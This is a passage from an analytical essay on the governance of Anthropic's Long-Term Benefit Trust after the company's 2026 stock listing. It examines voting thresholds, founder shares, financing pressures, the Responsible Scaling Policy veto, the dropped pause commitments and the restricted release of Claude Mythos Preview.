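The effect of the reported 85% threshold depends on whether it still applies after the listing and whether it counts the Class F votes. Neither is confirmed. If both are true, the founders would start with 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, which holds the other 49.9%. That is about 70% of the Class A votes. Under a 75% rule, they would need just under half.

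By the same arithmetic, no coalition could end the Trust without the founders, because all Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the votes. The founders could not easily act alone either, since Class A holders with slightly more than 30% of that class's votes could stop them. If the test counted all outstanding shares, not voting would have the same effect as voting against the change.

The founders' own shares would make their task somewhat easier. Lichtenberg puts their Class A holdings at about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. If Amazon's and Google's stakes are entirely Class N, the founders hold about 15% of Class A and would need around 65% of the remaining votes. This advantage would shrink as they gave shares away, unless they kept the votes through proxies.

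The founders would have considerable power even if the test excluded Class F, as the old one reportedly excluded Class T. With about 15% of Class A, they could come close to blocking an 85% vote with those shares alone. So if the threshold is still 85%, the override no longer gives outside investors much protection against the trustees. Morley and colleagues had presented it as a safeguard for stockholders, but since the listing its use would depend largely on the seven founders.

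### After the founders leave

The end of the Class F share would strengthen the Trust against the remaining founders. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, because it would still elect most of the board and no single holder would control the other seats. But if there is an 85% override, a coalition of outside investors could then also use it without the founders' consent, provided it had an overwhelming majority of the Class A votes.

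At that point the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL. One group would come up for election each year. Companies once widely used this structure, called a staggered board, to slow hostile takeovers. If each group included one of the three directors elected by ordinary stockholders, a buyer with most of the Class A stock would need three annual elections to replace all three, and would still face four Class T directors.

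Staggered terms could also slow the trustees. Unless a company's certificate provides otherwise, Delaware law lets stockholders remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The Trust's power to dismiss a director who neglects the mission would therefore depend on the certificate allowing removal without cause.

The Class T stock has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that it will cease to exist or pass to someone not bound by the mission. The company said in the S-1 that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But without the Trust, it would again be up to ordinary stockholders to enforce that duty, the weakness Anthropic created the Trust to correct.

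## Does the Trust restrain commercial pressure?

The argument that the Trust restrains commercial pressure has four premises:

1. The trustees gain nothing from Anthropic's profits.
2. The trustees choose most of the directors.
3. Those directors would refuse a profitable act that harmed the mission.
4. Nobody driven by profit could reverse their refusal.

The trustees own no stock, although a trustee can go on to a paid job at the company, as Cuéllar did. They have the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was empty in late October 2026. People with a financial interest might also be able to reverse a refusal, since the founders own a great deal of stock and would probably decide whether any stockholder override succeeded. The directors' behavior is harder to predict because no legal document settles it. Much depends on what the company would lose by refusing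 and on whether the decision reaches the directors at all.

### The money at stake

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that the public sale raised about $81 billion. A private placement, with Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers, brought the total to $107.3 billion, the largest listing on record. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

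At that valuation, a 5% fall in the share price after news of a delayed model would erase $100 billion. The people who run Anthropic would bear some of that loss. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. If each co-founder has about 240 million shares, as Lichtenberg estimated, each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give most of this away, which weakens the personal motive, but they may still want more to give. Employees who hold stock would also lose money, and managers need their goodwill.

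Anthropic also has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, probably because he counted more than leases. He gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, $800 billion is about twelve years of revenue, so the company has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered.

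Some of Anthropic's financing depends directly on sales. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt, but notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13%. Google can make slow sales expensive for Anthropic without a stockholder vote, so KSL's report that Anthropic had insulated itself from investor pressure is fair only as a description of such votes.

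However, Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised the boards of AI companies to work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Losing a full quarter's revenue, at the third-quarter rate, would cost Anthropic about 13% of that cash. Delaying a model would cost far less, since customers would keep paying for the older ones. The directors could therefore hold back a model for three months without endangering the company.

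According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Directors who indefinitely refused to allow this because they thought it too dangerous would be rejecting the plan on which investors had just valued the company.

### Who decides on a release

The directors can refuse only proposals that are brought to them. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, who has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

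Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. Sharma explains that under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans for development or release are acceptable. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the work. Directors who object to a release would therefore usually have to overrule the managers, which takes more resolve than declining to approve a proposal.

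One important exception applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead with a model relies heavily on the argument that the model adds relatively little danger because other companies' systems already pose similar risks. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, the document in which the company assesses the danger. This gives the trustees their own veto, although it comes from company policy and not from their stock. The veto may be part of what the Wall Street Journal meant when it wrote, in the article that Bilanz ran, that the Trust can block important decisions.

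The veto covers an argument that a company in a race will be tempted to make, since it can nearly always point to a rival taking the same risks. But managers prepare the case for release, so they have a good deal of influence over whether it relies "heavily" on comparison with rivals. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before proceeding, and how the managers, the board and the Trust would settle a disagreement. The board can also amend the policy after consulting the Trust, so a majority of directors could presumably remove the veto over the trustees' objections. The trustees' remedy would be to replace directors, which takes time.

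OpenAI has a broader power of this kind. Its Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI put this in a memorandum with California's attorney general. However, Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separated from the business. Many directors of the OpenAI nonprofit also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits." Paul Christiano, a founding member of the Trust, joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote.

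### The pause commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause work on more dangerous models if its safeguards fell short, even if competitors continued. This looks like the kind of decision Anthropic created the Trust to handle. Such commitments matter most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped them as pausing was becoming more expensive.

The Trust's formal role in such a change is to advise the board before it votes. Narasimhan did not join until April, so the directors the Trust had chosen made up at most three of the board's six members at the time. They could not have won a vote on their own, and whether they could have blocked one would have depended on how the board broke ties.

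The decision doesn't show that the directors put profit first. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, because most of the measures it favours would work only if the whole industry adopted them. Someone devoted to the mission could agree, because a lone pause would give less careful companies the lead. But not slowing down also suits Anthropic's finances, so we can't tell from the decision which reason persuaded the board. The trustees' advice and the directors' votes would be much better evidence. Constantin reported that, on the eve of the listing, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organizers cited the February decision.

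The case also bears on what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts starkly with profit, a question that Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, discussed with Frazier (2026) in the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. The commitments to pause were part of a policy that the board could amend, and they lasted until Anthropic no longer wanted them. The Trust's right to elect directors is harder to remove because it belongs to a class of stock. But that right doesn't protect any particular promise, so a safety policy lasts only as long as the directors support it.

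### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later Anthropic made a decision that better fits the defenders' account. It judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Trustees reportedly encouraged the restriction. If they did, this is the best-known example of the Trust influencing a decision about a model, and it happened when the Trust had only three members.

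The restriction cost Anthropic sales, because it could have sold a model well ahead of its competitors' to everyone. The situation also resembles Anthropic's 2023 example of leaders tempted to be first to market. On 9 June, the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

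Even so, encouragement is weaker evidence than refusal. Anthropic's managers publicly argued for the restriction themselves, and there is no report that they wanted a general release and gave way to the trustees or the Class T directors. The delay was also short enough for a rich company to absorb easily. The episode suggests that trustees can support managers who are already inclined to be careful, but managers determined to release the model would have been a much harder test.

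### When a board has the power and still loses

OpenAI's board faced such a test in November 2023. On 17 November it used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that a board can exercise a valid power and still fail to keep its decision in place. It doesn't show that profit defeated safety, because an independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. Anthropic's trustees could respond to a similar revolt by appointing firmer directors, but those directors would still need the employees to stay.

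### Why the lack of a public clash proves little

There is no public record of the Trust or its directors openly fighting Anthropic's management over a model. This is poor evidence either that the company is keeping to its mission or that the Trust is too weak to object, because trustees who agree with management look the same from outside as trustees who cannot resist it.

If managers release a model and the Class T directors raise no objection, the directors may have studied the risks and found them acceptable, had doubts but expected to lose, or never learned enough to have doubts. A powerful Trust might even produce fewer disputes than a weak one, because managers who expected a refusal would drop a reckless plan before anyone outside the company heard of it.

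A comment under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the Trust has the hard job of acting against people with huge incentives, and that its rules could easily leave it weak in practice even if their drafters meant well. That possibility is a reason not to read too much into the four seats, but it isn't evidence that the Trust has failed.

Some events would help show which explanation is right. If the trustees refused to approve a Risk Report and Anthropic then held back the model, the trustees would have shown real power. If Anthropic released the model over their recorded objection, that would show they lacked it. It would also help to see minutes in which Class T directors forced changes to a launch, or a trustee's stated reasons for resigning. Companies rarely publish this kind of information. As Aprill said in discussing OpenAI, "it's really hard to know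 how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to disclose so little.

### Anthropic's defence and its critics

In 2023 Anthropic intended the Trust for rare, high-stakes decisions, and Morley and colleagues called it a modest experiment. That limited role is easier to defend than the broader check on AI development that Anthropic described in 2026, but it is hard to test because a safeguard for rare emergencies can look sound for years before anyone needs it.

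Frazier called the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but thought that choosing five people for such consequential work was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Any board is a gamble on character to some degree, and members of an ordinary board also have a financial motive to favour stockholders. The Trust removes that motive from the people who choose the directors but gives them no strong opposing motive, so much still depends on their conscience and reputation.

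Mowshowitz thinks that in the S-1 Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also objects that the Trust is a good-governance body, not a safety body. A decent reply is that the 2023 dispute at OpenAI was about candour and trust, and people with long experience of institutions may handle such a dispute better than safety researchers would. But Anthropic has given the Trust a veto over some Risk Reports, which requires the trustees to judge a technical argument themselves instead of leaving it to the directors they elected. The lack of a safety researcher among the trustees is therefore a more serious gap than it would be if they only chose directors.

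The Wall Street Journal complained of secrecy around the Trust while executives were promoting Anthropic's fast-growing revenue to investors. Publishing the Trust Agreement answered the complaint about undisclosed rules but didn't reveal how the trustees use their powers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the Trust and the board weak and influenced by investors, as well as opaque. The charge of investor influence needs some adjustment since the listing, because Amazon and Google now hold stock without a general vote, but they still have influence as suppliers and financiers.

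### The complaint that investors have too little say

Kahn reported that some critics worry instead that the founders' special stock and the Trust together would leave public stockholders little say over the company's direction. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters article, also noted that holders of Class A stock may have little practical influence. KSL added that large American companies have mostly moved towards electing every director each year, which makes them more responsive to stockholders on matters such as pay and strategy. Anthropic plans to move away from annual elections of every director after most of its founders have left.

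The Trust Agreement is hard for outside investors to enforce. Sharma reports that to sue under it, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and must keep that much throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share. If the founders' 1.7 billion shares are about 15% of Class A, a 10% stake would be more than 1.1 billion shares, worth roughly $120 billion at first-day trading prices, which very few investors could assemble. Anthropic, the voting trustees and the Founder LLC can each enforce the agreement without meeting the threshold, and investors may have other legal remedies that don't require meeting it.

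Anthropic can reply that nobody had to buy the stock. It disclosed the structure three weeks before the sale, and investors still paid more than the proposed range, so they accepted the terms, perhaps because they expected the founders and the Trust to favour growth anyway. The complaint also partly describes the Trust's purpose, since stockholders who could easily replace the directors could punish them for putting safety first.

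However, the high threshold also hinders cautious investors. A pension fund that thought the trustees were neglecting catastrophic risks would have as much trouble enforcing the agreement as a hedge fund that thought they were neglecting profit.
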